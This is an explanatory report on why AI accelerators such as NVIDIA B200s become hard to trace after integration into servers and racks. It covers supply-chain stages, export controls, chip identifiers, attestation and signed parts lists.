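# How AI Chips Become Hard to Trace Once They Are Built Into Servers

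## How an accelerator becomes part of a server

An AI accelerator is a processor built for AI computation, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU). It starts out as a separate object, but most large accelerators reach their users inside servers. Supermicro's *GPU SuperServer SYS-A22GA-NBRT*, an ordinary example, holds two Intel Xeon processors and eight B200 GPUs in a chassis about 44 centimetres high and 84 deep. Supermicro builds the server, and NVIDIA, the largest designer of AI accelerators, designs the GPUs.

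Suppose a company outside the United States buys one of these servers. The buyer has a purchase order, an invoice and a delivery record, all for one server. Customs has the electronic export information, which the exporter files with the US government before the goods leave. It covers the parties, the destination, the quantity and a code for the type of goods. NVIDIA has a record of its earlier sale of an eight-GPU board to Supermicro. Even if all these records are accurate, it may take considerable work to establish which eight GPUs are in the server.

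### From die to rack

NVIDIA owns no chip factories. Foundries such as TSMC and Samsung make its silicon wafers, according to NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026). Each wafer holds many copies of a circuit. Once cut out, each copy is called a die. SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung supply the memory. A packaging process called CoWoS then mounts the die and memory on a common base, and the resulting package is the accelerator.

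The contract manufacturers Hon Hai (better known as Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet then assemble and test NVIDIA's final products. For a machine like Supermicro's, the accelerator goes onto a module, a small removable board with its own connectors. NVIDIA's format for these modules is SXM, and Foxconn makes most of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly mulls socketed design for Blackwell B300 AI GPUs*. Eight modules then go onto a baseboard, a larger board whose switch chips let the GPUs exchange data with one another.

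ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA DGX versus NVIDIA HGX What is the Difference* recounts that in the P100 generation, each server maker designed its own baseboard, bought loose modules from NVIDIA and screwed them down itself. This process was notorious for going wrong, and one large manufacturer in Texas allegedly cracked many trays of GPUs because its thermal paste was too thick. From the next generation on, NVIDIA standardised the baseboard and began to deliver it with GPUs and coolers already installed, under the name HGX. By the time of the H100, a server maker could no longer buy single modules and build its own eight-GPU board. This affects tracing because the choice of which eight accelerators sit together is now made on NVIDIA's side of the sale, while the choice of which server gets the board is made on the server maker's side. No single company therefore routinely links both the accelerators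 to the board and the board to the server.

That sale is normally the first time ownership leaves the designer. Until then, contractors have been building to NVIDIA's order. An integrator, a company that builds accelerators and other parts into finished servers or racks, buys the baseboard, and ownership passes again when the integrator sells the server. Each contract of sale sets exactly when ownership passes, which may be at the factory gate or on delivery. But NVIDIA also sells whole rack-scale systems, and according to its *Segment Information*, a note to its accounts, some customers that buy directly from the company hire a third-party integrator to complete the build. That integrator may handle thousands of accelerators that it never owns.

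Many manufacturers number the stages of server manufacturing from 1 to 12. Gigabyte's *Server Manufacturing Levels* gives the usual meanings of the four most common levels: L6 is a "barebones" machine with a chassis, motherboard, power supply and cooling, which may not yet have any GPUs; L10 is a complete server; L11 is a rack of servers with its network, power and cooling connected; and L12 is a cluster of several racks. The boundaries vary between manufacturers. Lockwood's *Manufacturing level* gives a more practical test for L10, which is whether the server can boot into an operating system. L10 is the most important stage for accelerators because the GPUs are typically installed then, and Gigabyte's L10 tests include component detection, in which the assembled server identifies its parts.

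These stages can take place in different countries. Wiwynn's *Supply Chain Topology* shows how one Taiwanese manufacturer divides the work. The company carries out L5 and L6 in Tainan and in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, and L10 and L11 in Mexico, Czechia and Johor Bahru, then delivers to data centres in the Americas, Europe and Asia. Its partners ship key components directly. An empty chassis and the accelerators that will go into it can therefore cross different borders, under different paperwork, before they are assembled together.

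### Cards, baseboards and rack-scale systems

How far a finished server can be taken apart depends on the form of the hardware. The simplest form is a plug-in card, which holds the accelerator, its memory and usually its cooler, and fits into a standard expansion slot. Anyone who can open the case can remove the card and install it in another machine that has a free slot and enough power and cooling. NVIDIA's list of products that came under US export licensing requirements in October 2023 includes such cards, among them the L4 and L40S for data centres and the RTX 4090 for gaming PCs.

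Technicians can replace a single GPU module on an eight-module baseboard or remove the whole baseboard from the server. In Lenovo's service manual *Install the B200 GPU baseboard*, each module is a replaceable part that screws onto the baseboard, and the loaded baseboard is a larger part that fastens into the chassis with eighteen more screws. Lenovo reserves the work for trained technicians, who also have to refit cold plates, cables, the power and processor assemblies and the fans before the server can run again. ServeTheHome needed two people to move a tray of eight B200 modules from another maker's server. Lenovo evidently expects modules to fail in service, since it advises customers to keep the reusable service kits on site for future replacements.

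Rack-scale systems remove the finer of these two levels. A GB300 NVL72 is one rack that runs as a single machine, with 72 GPUs and 36 of NVIDIA's Grace CPUs. In Gigabyte's version, each compute tray carries two "superchips", which works out to 18 trays, with one CPU and two GPUs per superchip. The processors are soldered to the board. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra “B300” AI GPUs For GB300 Servers* (2024) predicted a switch to sockets, which would have let technicians replace a GPU much like a desktop processor. But Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GB200 production ramps up after suppliers tackle AI server overheating*, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that two suppliers had trouble installing the new board and that NVIDIA went back to the older layout, in which individual GPUs can't be replaced.

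A technician can remove a tray from such a rack, or a board from the tray, but not an individual GPU. Lenovo's *Remove the GB200-NVL4 board*, which covers a smaller related system, describes removing the entire board with purpose-made jigs and fixtures. A factory list of which GPUs share a board should therefore stay accurate for longer, but replacing one failed GPU now also means moving a healthy GPU and a CPU.

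Both of the larger forms remain on sale in the Rubin generation, as an eight-GPU baseboard called the HGX Rubin NVL8 and as a 72-GPU rack. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) write that the rack itself has become the unit of compute in the 72-GPU version. Sales terms make the two forms even harder to tell apart. Supermicro's *GPU SuperServer SYS-421GE-NBRT-LCC* holds eight B200 GPUs on an ordinary baseboard, but Supermicro sells it only as part of a complete rack. The unit on an invoice may therefore be larger than what a technician would call a server.

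### How the hardware reaches its users

The same GPU can reach a data centre by several routes, the shortest of which is a purchase from the designer. NVIDIA's definition of a direct customer covers cloud providers and AI model makers, which use the hardware, as well as server manufacturers, board makers, integrators and distributors, which mostly pass it on. These sales are concentrated. One direct customer accounted for 22% of NVIDIA's revenue in fiscal 2026 and another for 14%, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026).

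Other end customers buy from a server builder such as Supermicro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte or HPE. Still others buy through distributors and resellers, and this part of the network is hard to survey. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) names only three major distributors, TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics. These rarely sell directly to end customers and instead work with many small resellers around the world. On the longest of these routes, ownership can pass four times, from NVIDIA to a server builder, then to a distributor, a reseller and finally the user, and NVIDIA is a party only to the first sale.

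A figure in NVIDIA's accounts suggests that a designer knows less about its chips as they move through the supply chain. The company estimates that 76% of its fiscal 2026 data-centre revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan was attributable to end customers based in the United States and Europe. NVIDIA would have less need to estimate this if it had a record of the end customer for every unit. However, the figure is an accounting estimate about where companies are based, and it does not establish what NVIDIA knows about particular machines.

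### Why governments follow chips, and where a trace breaks

Governments care about the whole route because chips are one of the few inputs to AI that a state can physically withhold. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy, but officials can count chips, only a handful of firms can make them, and a large cluster of them draws enough electricity to be hard to hide. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) bases its case for regulating computing power on these properties, but warns that regulation could also leak commercial secrets and give buyers a reason to evade the rules. The United States has acted on similar reasoning since August 2022, when it began to require export licences (government permission to send particular goods to a particular destination or customer) for NVIDIA's A100 and H100 chips bound for China and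 Russia. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs these controls. Diversion is the movement of controlled goods to a place or user that BIS has not authorised.

According to NVIDIA, the 2022 export restrictions covered the chips and any system or board that incorporates them, so an accelerator remains controlled after it is installed in a server. Since October 2023, the licensing requirement has also applied to customers whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in China or certain other countries, so an investigator needs to know who has an accelerator as well as where it is. The date also matters because the rules keep changing. NVIDIA designed the H20 to comply with earlier limits, but the chip needed a licence for China from April 2025. In February 2026, the government licensed small shipments of the stronger H200 to specific Chinese customers,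 on condition that the chips first pass an inspection in the United States.

Sellers have only a limited duty to check where their goods go after a sale. Avellar and Grunewald explain that NVIDIA and the server builders are not liable for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells the goods on, unless they have "knowledge" that the reseller intends to divert them. A seller must inquire when there are warning signs, and may not deliberately avoid information. Foreign resellers are also liable under US law, but proving a case against one is harder because it can require access to company records, and sometimes to premises, in a country that has no arrangement for providing it.

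Traceability is the ability to follow an identified item from its maker to its present holder, and back. A chain of custody is the sequence of holders between them, with a record at each handover. Custody differs from ownership because a freight carrier, warehouse or hired integrator can have custody of a server that belongs to somebody else. Avellar and Grunewald would have auditors compare shipping documents (carrier tracking data, air waybills or bills of lading, warehouse receiving reports), but these mostly establish who had custody of a shipment. They can show that a server arrived where it should have without showing which accelerators it contained. Even for the shipment itself, Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of checking export documents as low, since people can forge papers and hide behind obscure corporate structures.

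Even with honest paperwork, a trace from an accelerator to its holder can fail in three ways. The first is that nobody recorded which server the accelerator went into. If an integrator fits a baseboard and writes down only the server's serial number, no later search will recover the link. US law generally does not fill this gap at the holder's end. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the ordinary record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs, although BIS does require them from Data Center Validated End Users, a special category of approved data-centre operators.

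A trace also fails when the link exists but the person who needs it cannot see it. BIS, the Census Bureau and US customs can read an exporter's filings, but the government does not publish them. An outside auditor would need BIS to arrange access before checking a shipment against them, and BIS has not yet done so. An investigator may likewise be unable to see an integrator's build records or a foreign reseller's sales ledger.

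The last possibility is that the link is out of date. If a technician replaces a failed module, the factory's list of eight GPUs is wrong by one. Government records also go out of date, because licence applications and export filings show what has shipped over time, not what a site currently holds. New record-keeping at the factory would not keep the link current. Someone would have to report each change after the sale, and that duty would fall on data centres and repair shops that may never have dealt with the chip's designer.

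## What identifies a chip, a board and a server

A record of which server an accelerator is in has to identify both, and an accelerator has several identifiers. NVIDIA's *Device Queries*, the reference for the software library that reads data from the company's GPUs, lists four ways a program can select a GPU: by its index, its address on the server's internal data bus, its board serial number or its UUID, a long identifier that the driver reports. Only the serial number and the UUID stay with the GPU when a technician moves it. The index and the bus address describe a position in the server, so the next GPU in that position will probably have the same ones.

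An identifier is a name, such as a serial number. An identity, in the strict sense, is the thing the name refers to, such as one particular GPU. (Vendors use the word more loosely, and NVIDIA applies it to a secret key inside a device.) Authentication is proof that the name and the thing belong together. A serial number on a label or in a spreadsheet shows which GPU is meant, but does not prove that the GPU at hand is that one. This rarely matters to a technician handling a warranty claim, who has no reason to doubt the label, but an export investigator may have reason to doubt it.

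### From the silicon outwards

NVIDIA's B200 and AMD's rival accelerator, the Instinct MI350X, both come on removable modules and have broadly similar sets of identifiers. The innermost identifier is in the silicon, and AMD's version is a Public Serial Number or a Processor Product Identification Number. A customer who enters either number in AMD's provenance service, or scans the product's barcode, can get a signed parts list that includes the chip's production lot, its wafer and the die's position on that wafer. The service mainly covers individual silicon components so far, but AMD plans to extend it to larger assemblies.

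Identifying a large accelerator is more complicated because one package can contain several dies. *drm/amd/pm*, Lazar's change to AMD's Linux driver, added code that fetches separate identifiers for the dies in one family of chips and uses the first base die's serial number by default. NVIDIA's closest public equivalent appears to be the Per Device Identifier, which NVIDIA's library can read from supported GPUs from the P100's generation onward.

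A chip signs messages with its device key, a secret number that should never leave the chip. The key therefore can't serve as a name, but its certificate can. A certificate is a signed public statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular device. On the ConnectX-9, one of NVIDIA's network chips, the factory writes a certificate into write-protected memory, according to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*. The chip also generates more certificates each time it boots, but these are lost when the power goes off. A database that uses certificates as lasting names should therefore record the one from the factory.

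The UUID is the identifier that administrators of a running server are most likely to see in software. NVIDIA describes it as globally unique and immutable, but warns that it doesn't correspond to anything printed on the board. An investigator with a list of UUIDs from a data centre therefore can't match it to labels or invoices unless someone has recorded which serial number goes with each UUID. Counting UUIDs can also overstate the number of physical GPUs, because software can divide one GPU into several smaller virtual ones, each with its own UUID.

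The module's serial number is more useful for tracing because it is printed on the board and can also be read through software. NVIDIA calls it the board serial number, and the number the driver reports matches the one on the board's sticker. According to a guide by NVIDIA (2023), a person can read the sticker or scan its barcode, and an administrator can query the driver or the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer used to monitor a server remotely. Some servers have no such controller, and some controllers can't list GPU serial numbers.

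AMD also identifies the board and the chip separately. The Linux kernel documentation for AMD GPUs lists two different fields, a serial number that comes from a memory chip on the board and a "unique_id". AMD's management tool reports which physical slot a module occupies. AMD added this to help users match software names to hardware, because the tool numbers GPUs in the order it detects them.

The baseboard has a serial number too. NVIDIA's guide includes a sample record for one, with a model name, part number, serial number and production date. The record also has an entry for a chassis, but the chassis serial number is blank. The sample record for a single GPU module shows the same serial number as the baseboard's. The number is probably a placeholder, but the repetition illustrates why a usable record also needs the part number, since a serial number alone doesn't show what kind of part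 it belongs to.

Server builders assign the server's serial number, normally print it on the outside of the machine, and use it for sales and warranty records. On Blackwell GPUs, the generation that includes the B200, software can link the GPU to its server. NVIDIA's *nvmlPlatformInfo_v2_t* describes a record that contains the serial number of the chassis around the GPU, along with the GPU's slot and tray. "Chassis" may mean more than a single server here, because in *nvmlPlatformInfo_v1_t*, the version this record replaces, a field of the same length holds the rack's identifier.

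One query can identify both a GPU and the machine around it, which no label does. But NVIDIA says parts of the record come from the platform, meaning the surrounding machine, and programs request the record separately from the GPU's signed attestation report. Without further evidence, an investigator should treat the chassis number as another identifier, not as proof of where the GPU is.

A rack-scale system also has a serial number from the company that builds the rack. The owner may add an asset tag, a label whose number is meaningful only in the owner's inventory. The entries below for servers, racks and asset tags describe common practice, which varies between companies.

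| Identifier | Who assigns it | Where it is | Can you read it with the power off? | Do you have to open the machine? | What happens when someone replaces the part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon identifier | Chip designer | In the chip | Not from the chip; a product barcode may lead to it | No, if the chip is running | It leaves with the old chip |
| Device key and certificate | Chip designer | Key in the chip or a separate security chip; certificate in protected memory | No | No, if the chip is running | Both leave with the part that holds them |
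| Driver's UUID | Chip designer | Reported by the driver | No | No, if the chip is running | The new GPU reports a different UUID |
| Module serial number | Module's vendor, such as NVIDIA or AMD | On a label and in the module's memory | Yes, from the label | Yes for the label; no through software | The new module brings its own number |
| Baseboard serial number | Baseboard's vendor; NVIDIA for HGX | In the board's memory, usually also on a label | Yes, from a label | Yes for a label; no through software | The new baseboard brings its own number |
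| Server serial number | Server builder | On an outside label and in the server's memory | Yes | No | It normally survives the replacement of parts inside |
| Rack serial number | Rack builder | On a label and in management software | Yes | No | It normally survives the replacement of a tray |
| Asset tag | Owner | On a label and in the owner's inventory | Yes | No, if the tag is on the outside | The owner decides whether to reuse or retire it |

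The identifiers that are easy to read from outside belong to the server and the rack, while reading those most closely tied to the accelerator generally requires a running machine. The device key is the only entry in the table that can also be used for authentication.

### How a chip proves its identity

NVIDIA (2025) defines device attestation as a process in which a device proves its authenticity or identity to another party. The device signs a message with its private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. As far as anyone knows, producing a valid signature without the private key is computationally infeasible.

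Suppose an auditor wants to authenticate one of the eight B200s in a server. *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer's post on NVIDIA's forum, outlines the sequence for Hopper, the generation before Blackwell. The auditor's software, called the verifier, first generates a nonce, a random number used only once. The nonce serves as a challenge, and the verifier requests a report answering it from the driver on the GPU's server.

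The driver passes the request to a control processor on the GPU. This processor returns measurements, which are cryptographic fingerprints of the software that controls the GPU, and signs them together with the nonce. In simplified form, the GPU computes

s = Sign(k, n ‖ m)

where k is the private key, n is the nonce, m is the set of measurements and ‖ joins the two pieces of data. Because the signature covers a new nonce, a recording of last month's reply will fail the check.

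The verifier must still establish whose key made the signature. It requests the GPU's certificate, which contains the public key and is signed with another key higher up. That key has its own certificate, and the chain continues up to a root key that belongs to NVIDIA. The verifier already holds a trusted copy of the root's public key, so it can check every link. NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* shows such a chain for the BlueField-3, a network processor that sends all its certificates on request and signs its measurements with the private key that matches the last certificate. NVIDIA also runs a public web service, Device Identity Services, that supplies NVIDIA certificates for attestation.

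The verifier must also check whether NVIDIA has revoked any certificate in the chain. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* describes this check for a related set of certificates, those behind the driver's reference measurements. The result can be "good", "revoked" or "unknown", and the query has its own nonce so that nobody can reuse an old "good" result. After checking the certificates, the verifier checks the signature on the GPU's report and compares the measurements with NVIDIA's reference values. A mismatch can reveal altered or unexpected software even on a genuine GPU.

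All of this depends on the maker. NVIDIA (2026) states that the separate security chips in its systems carry certificates rooted in an NVIDIA root certificate, and that it doesn't support third-party alternatives. Cloud providers, which are among the largest buyers, must verify that their hardware is authentic and need suppliers' help to do so, according to *Chip Traceability Viewpoint*, a session at a centre run by NIST, the US standards agency (Andersen, Eilertson and colleagues, 2026).

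### What a valid reply leaves open

A valid reply proves that something holding a particular private key answered after the verifier issued the challenge. If the key has never left the chip, the chip itself must have answered. In NVIDIA's design, only the attesting part is supposed to know or have access to the key. It is less clear how far a government could rely on this against a determined state. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, criticizes policy proposals for invoking "cryptographic attestation" without assessing what engineers can build, at what cost and against which adversary. He argues that governments should aim for hardware that reveals tampering, since tamper-proofing is too high a standard.

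The reply doesn't establish where the chip is, because the GPU signs a nonce and measurements of its software, neither of which contains a location. Some researchers propose estimating the location by timing how long the reply takes to reach servers in known places, but this requires more equipment and assumptions about the network.

It also doesn't establish which server holds the chip. The same GPU, with the same key, could produce a valid reply from one server on Monday and from another on Friday. Intel's Trust Authority, a service that checks attestation evidence, can combine a result for a protected virtual machine on an Intel processor with one for an NVIDIA GPU. This comes closer to linking two parts of a machine, but Intel describes the evidence for each as independent. Two valid signatures don't by themselves give the chassis's serial number or show that the processor and GPU are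 in the same chassis.

The factory certificate also doesn't prove who owns a device. It ties a key to the device, and neither changes when the device is sold. An owner could in principle add a cryptographic counterpart to the asset tag, because the ConnectX-9 has spare slots where customers can install their own certificate chains. Such a certificate could show that a company once enrolled the chip in its systems. It would be much weaker evidence that the company still owned the chip, unless the company reliably removed the certificate at each sale.

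### Boxed, firewalled and faulty machines

A boxed server in a warehouse has no power, so its GPUs can't report their UUIDs or answer a challenge. An inspector can read the server's serial number from the carton or the chassis, but that number doesn't directly identify the chips inside. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that location checks built on attestation similarly offer limited visibility during shipping and warehousing.

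The inspector could open the server and look for the labels on the modules. This can take much the same heavy work as a repair, for which Lenovo's *Remove the GPU baseboard* calls for a lift platform. Some labels may be visible before the baseboard is removed, but few warehouses would want an inspector to open a customer's new machine. NVIDIA doesn't seem to expect customers to reach the GPUs in its DGX B300 server. The contents list of the *DGX B300 Service Manual* covers power supplies, fans, memory and drives, but not GPU modules.

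Unpacking and starting the server would make attestation possible if the warehouse had enough power and cooling. Usually, the practical way to learn which chips are in the box will be to check a record made before it was packed.

If a server is running behind a firewall, an administrator inside the network can read its GPUs' UUIDs and serial numbers without opening the machine, but an outsider needs the owner's cooperation. In Intel's arrangement, the driver on the GPU's own server supplies the evidence, and Intel's service forwards it to NVIDIA's verification service. A strict firewall would block that traffic.

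An auditor can still authenticate a GPU behind the firewall if the owner is willing to help. An administrator could receive the nonce from the auditor, run the request inside the network and send back the signed report. If anyone altered the report on the way, the signature check would fail. The auditor would know only that the GPU signed the report between the sending of the nonce and the arrival of the reply, so a slower exchange is weaker evidence that the chip is answering now.

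The auditor would also see only the GPUs that the administrator chose to query. Eight valid replies with eight different certificates are good evidence of eight genuine GPUs, but they don't show that the site has no ninth GPU or that all eight are in the server named in the covering email. The auditor would need a complete inventory or a visit to establish either.

A faulty chip may be impossible to authenticate even in a running server. NVIDIA's library has an error for a GPU that has "fallen off the bus" or become inaccessible for some other reason, and a program that requests the GPU's serial number can get this error instead. A technician can still open the machine and read the module's serial number from its label, but the label cannot authenticate the chip. If the fault is permanent, it may never be possible to authenticate the chip.

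Administrators can sometimes identify a GPU that has stopped responding by comparing the GPUs that still respond with an earlier inventory. Dell's *PowerEdge* support article describes a milder case, in which one of a server's ten GPUs reports memory errors but shows no physical sign of a problem. Support staff find its slot by taking the serial number from the driver's output and looking it up in the server's hardware report. This works only if the serial number appears in both. If the GPU is completely dead and nobody saved an inventory, the serial numbers of the other nine aren't enough to identify it.

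A remote verifier cannot tell a dead GPU from one that somebody has unplugged, put in storage or moved to another country, since none of them replies. Missing replies are therefore weak evidence of diversion on their own, especially in a large data centre where some hardware is always out of service. They do justify asking the owner for a repair record or the GPU itself.

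## The record that links a chip to its server

An inspector who finds a server still in its box has to rely on a record that someone made before packing it. The most useful kind is a parent-child record, which shows the module, board, server and rack that hold each chip. Each entry lists a part (the child) and the larger object that holds it (the parent). For example, a module is the parent of its chip and the child of its baseboard.

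### One server in 18 entries

The table below covers an invented server with one baseboard, eight modules and eight chips. A full record would have 18 entries, one for the server itself and one for each of these parts, but the table groups entries that work in the same way.

| Number of entries | Child | Parent | Question an entry answers | What you can't answer if one entry is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
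| 1 | Server S-100 | None; the entry gives the sales order | Who bought S-100? | Who bought the server and everything in it |
| 1 | Baseboard B-20 | Server S-100 | Which server holds B-20? | Which server holds any of the eight chips |
| 8 | Modules M-1 to M-8 | Baseboard B-20, slots 1 to 8 | Which board and slot hold M-5? | Which board holds that module and its chip |
| 8 | Chips C-1 to C-8 | Modules M-1 to M-8, in the same order | Which module carries C-5? | Which module carries that chip |

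Suppose an investigator has the identifier of chip C-5 and wants to know who bought it. The entry for C-5 lists module M-5, the entry for M-5 lists baseboard B-20, and the entry for B-20 lists server S-100, whose own entry gives the sales order. If only the entry for C-5 is missing, she may still be able to match the chip to M-5, since they are the only chip and module left unpaired. A missing baseboard entry is much worse because it cuts off all eight chips on the board from the server's record, and a large factory may have many other boards and servers to match up.

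Small gaps in the records also add up. If each of the three links between a chip and its server has an independent 95% chance of being intact, the investigator can trace a chip to its server with probability 0.95³, or about 86%, and would fail for about one chip in seven.

A repair desk usually starts with a server and wants to know what is inside it, while an investigator may start with a chip and want to know which server it is in. Both can use the same 18 entries, but only if the database can search by child as well as by parent. If a builder just files a parts list under each server's serial number, the repair desk can find its answer immediately, but someone has to search every list to find the investigator's chip.

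Entries also need dates, because technicians replace modules. The record goes out of date if nobody adds these changes. If module M-5 moves to another server and its old entry has no end date, it could appear to be in both servers at once.

The record for a rack-scale system has different levels. For Gigabyte's version of the GB300 rack, it would have one entry for the rack, 18 for the compute trays, 36 for the superchips and 72 for the GPUs, for a total of 127, not counting CPUs and switches. It would have no entries for removable GPU modules, because the GPUs are soldered to their boards.

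### How a factory makes the record, and why

On a typical assembly line, a worker scans the server's barcode and then the barcode on each major part as it goes in. The factory's software saves each pair of numbers, usually with the time and the workstation. Once the server can boot, a test program can read the parts' serial numbers electronically and compare them with the scans.

The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes shared hardware designs, covers the interfaces that make such readings possible in its specification *OCP GPU Accelerator Management Interfaces*. The specification applies to both plug-in cards and baseboards with several accelerators. For cards, it lists one standard format for inventory data and a separate protocol for attestation. An integrator can therefore learn the serial numbers of all eight modules during testing, even though they were already on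 the baseboard when it arrived.

Factories have good commercial reasons to keep these records. When a customer returns a failed module under warranty, the server builder can check that it is the one originally sold in that server. When a supplier discovers a faulty batch of parts, the builder can find the affected servers and contact only the customers who have them. Engineers can also compare failures with the build history. If most of the cracked modules came through one workstation, they can look for the cause there.

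But a recall doesn't always require an entry for each part. It may be enough to know that a particular batch of parts went into the servers built between Monday and Wednesday. IPC-1782, a traceability standard from the electronics trade association long known as IPC, has four levels for materials and four for manufacturing processes. The customer and manufacturer agree on the levels according to the risk. At the lower levels, a factory can meet the standard with batch records, but an investigator couldn't tell from those which server holds C-5.

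A builder probably records each accelerator individually, though it might track screws or capacitors only by the batch. Accelerators are among the most expensive parts of the server, and they have their own serial numbers, which warranty claims depend on. This inference from the builder's incentives is stronger for a large manufacturer with automated lines than for a small reseller that fits a few cards by hand.

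### Who has which entries

For the invented server, companies on NVIDIA's side of the sale can create 16 of the 18 entries, because they mount the chips on the modules and the modules on the baseboard. The integrator creates the other two, including the baseboard entry that the rest of the trace depends on. If the integrator's test program also reads the module serial numbers, the integrator can link the modules to the server directly. NVIDIA doesn't automatically learn any of this, because its sales record ends with the delivery of B-20.

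Distributors and resellers usually handle servers in sealed cartons. They can read the serial number of S-100 from the outside and have little reason to ask for the serial numbers of the chips inside. Their stock records therefore probably have one entry for each server, without separate entries for its chips.

The final user's administrator can rebuild most of the record from the serial numbers that a running server reports, without help from anyone further up the supply chain. This helps an honest data centre that has lost its paperwork, but it is less useful to an investigator who suspects the data centre, because the data centre would be producing the record itself.

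The contract determines which records a seller passes to the next buyer. An ordinary sale usually comes with an invoice, a packing list and a warranty, and all three can identify the machine by its server serial number alone. A large buyer can negotiate for a manifest, a file that lists the serial numbers of the main parts. A buyer of one used server will probably get whatever records the previous owner kept.

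When a cloud provider owns the chips and hires an integrator to install them, the provider has the purchase record, but the integrator sees which chips go into which servers. Unless the contract requires the integrator to hand over its build record, the provider has to read the serial numbers itself after delivery.

### Signed parts lists

Anyone can edit an ordinary manifest, but a digital signature lets the buyer check who issued it and whether anybody has altered it since. The best-developed format for a signed manifest is the platform certificate from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body that published version 2.1 of the specification in January 2026. A platform certificate is a signed statement that a particular machine contains a specific root of trust and a specific set of components. The root of trust, usually a small security chip with its own key, ties the certificate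 to that machine. The issuer can list each component's manufacturer, model and serial number.

In simplified form, the issuer computes

C = Sign(k, r ‖ L)

where k is the issuer's private key, r identifies the machine's root of trust and L is the list of components. The buyer's software first checks the signature, then checks that the machine in front of it really has the root of trust r. It reads the components that are actually installed, which gives a second list, L′, and compares the two. If L has M-5 in it and L′ has M-9 instead, somebody has changed a module since the issuer made the list.

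The signature is still valid after the change. It proves what the issuer asserted when it signed, but only the comparison with L′ gives evidence about the machine today. An investigator who has a copy of the certificate but no access to the server can therefore learn which modules were in S-100 when the certificate was signed, but not whether they are still there.

A platform certificate can list accelerators individually. Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Component Class Registry* (2023) provides codes for types of component, including one for GPUs, which it defines as processors for graphics, computing and artificial intelligence. It also has codes for circuit boards, server chassis and rack enclosures, so it covers the main levels of the parent-child record. But issuers don't have to use this registry, and those that do may list any processor under the broader category "General Processor".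 A search for GPUs across certificates could therefore miss some of them. Searching by serial number would be more reliable, provided the issuer entered the serial numbers.

NSA's *v2.1 Overview*, documentation from the US National Security Agency for a tool that makes these certificates, outlines version 2.1 with a single list of components rather than a hierarchy. A certificate could therefore list B-20 and all eight modules without showing which modules sit on which board. This hardly matters for a server with one GPU baseboard, since everything on the list is in the same machine. It would matter more if a certificate covered a whole rack, because technicians replace trays and boards separately.

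Integration often happens after a machine leaves its original manufacturer, so the format lets an integrator or reseller issue a delta certificate, which records later changes to the machine. For example, the manufacturer might certify S-100 as a barebones machine with no GPUs and ship it to an integrator in another country. The integrator then fits B-20 and issues a delta certificate listing the board and its eight modules. Together, the two certificates link the modules to the server.

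If the integrator never issues the delta, the original certificate will still pass its signature check, even though it lists no GPUs. Comparing the certificate with the installed hardware would reveal the GPUs, but only if the buyer's software checks for unlisted parts. The buyer must also decide whose deltas to trust, since anyone may issue a platform certificate. A valid signature from an unknown reseller proves that the reseller made the list, but the list may still be wrong.

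*Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Boyens, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes a prototype of this process that NIST built with manufacturers and tried out on real machines. A manufacturer or reseller creates the signed list, and the customer checks the machine against it on delivery and again while the machine is in use. Customers can also create their own lists, so a data centre could establish a baseline for servers that arrived without certificates.

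The prototype used verification tools contributed by server makers: Dell's Secured Component Verification tool, HPE's Platform Certificate Verification Tool and Intel's Transparent Supply Chain tools. The test machines were laptops and three kinds of ordinary server hardware, a Dell PowerEdge R650, an HPE ProLiant DL360 and an Intel server board. None was an eight-GPU machine. The prototype is good evidence that a manufacturer can bind a parts list to a server and that a customer can check it. It doesn't show that any of these tools would list eight accelerators by serial number, although the certificate format would allow it. Boyens and colleagues warn that some of the software was a proof of concept and that adopters should expect gaps.

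The guide deals with a different adversary from the one in an export case. In its example, a company buys replacement servers from a reseller it has used before, and the servers turn out to have counterfeit parts and embedded malware. The company is willing to run the comparison because it wants to know what is in its machines. An owner who has diverted a server has no such interest and can decline to share L′.

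*Supply Chain Assurance Using TCG Technology* (Schiffman and Wiseman, 2024) proposes using a root of trust to establish a device's origin, and lists less reliance on physically tracking devices through the supply chain among the benefits. This makes sense for buyers, because a buyer who can prove on arrival that a server is genuine has little reason to care which warehouses it passed through. But an export investigator needs to know the server's route, which a certificate of origin doesn't record.

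AMD's provenance service provides a signed parts list that traces a chip back to the factory that made it, whereas a platform certificate lists the parts in a machine. AMD calls its list a hardware bill of materials and follows a framework from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. The service can retrieve a new list for a given chip or check an existing list against AMD's records.

Each list covers one device, from the handover of the design to the finished silicon. AMD mentions export violations as one of the problems that make supply chains hard to secure, but the list ends before anyone has put the chip in a server. AMD also doesn't name its Instinct accelerators when describing what the service covers. If the service does cover them, it could help show that a chip is authentic, but an investigator would still need the integrator's records to find the server.

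### If NVIDIA supplies the whole tray

So far, the integrator has held the crucial baseboard entry, but that could change for the largest systems. JP Morgan expected NVIDIA to ship complete compute trays for its Vera Rubin generation, with the processors, cooling and interfaces already installed, according to Tom's Hardware's *JP Morgan says Nvidia is gearing up to sell entire AI servers*. The trays would arrive at L10, the stage at which a server can boot, and manufacturers that had designed their own boards and cooling would do little more than put the trays in racks.

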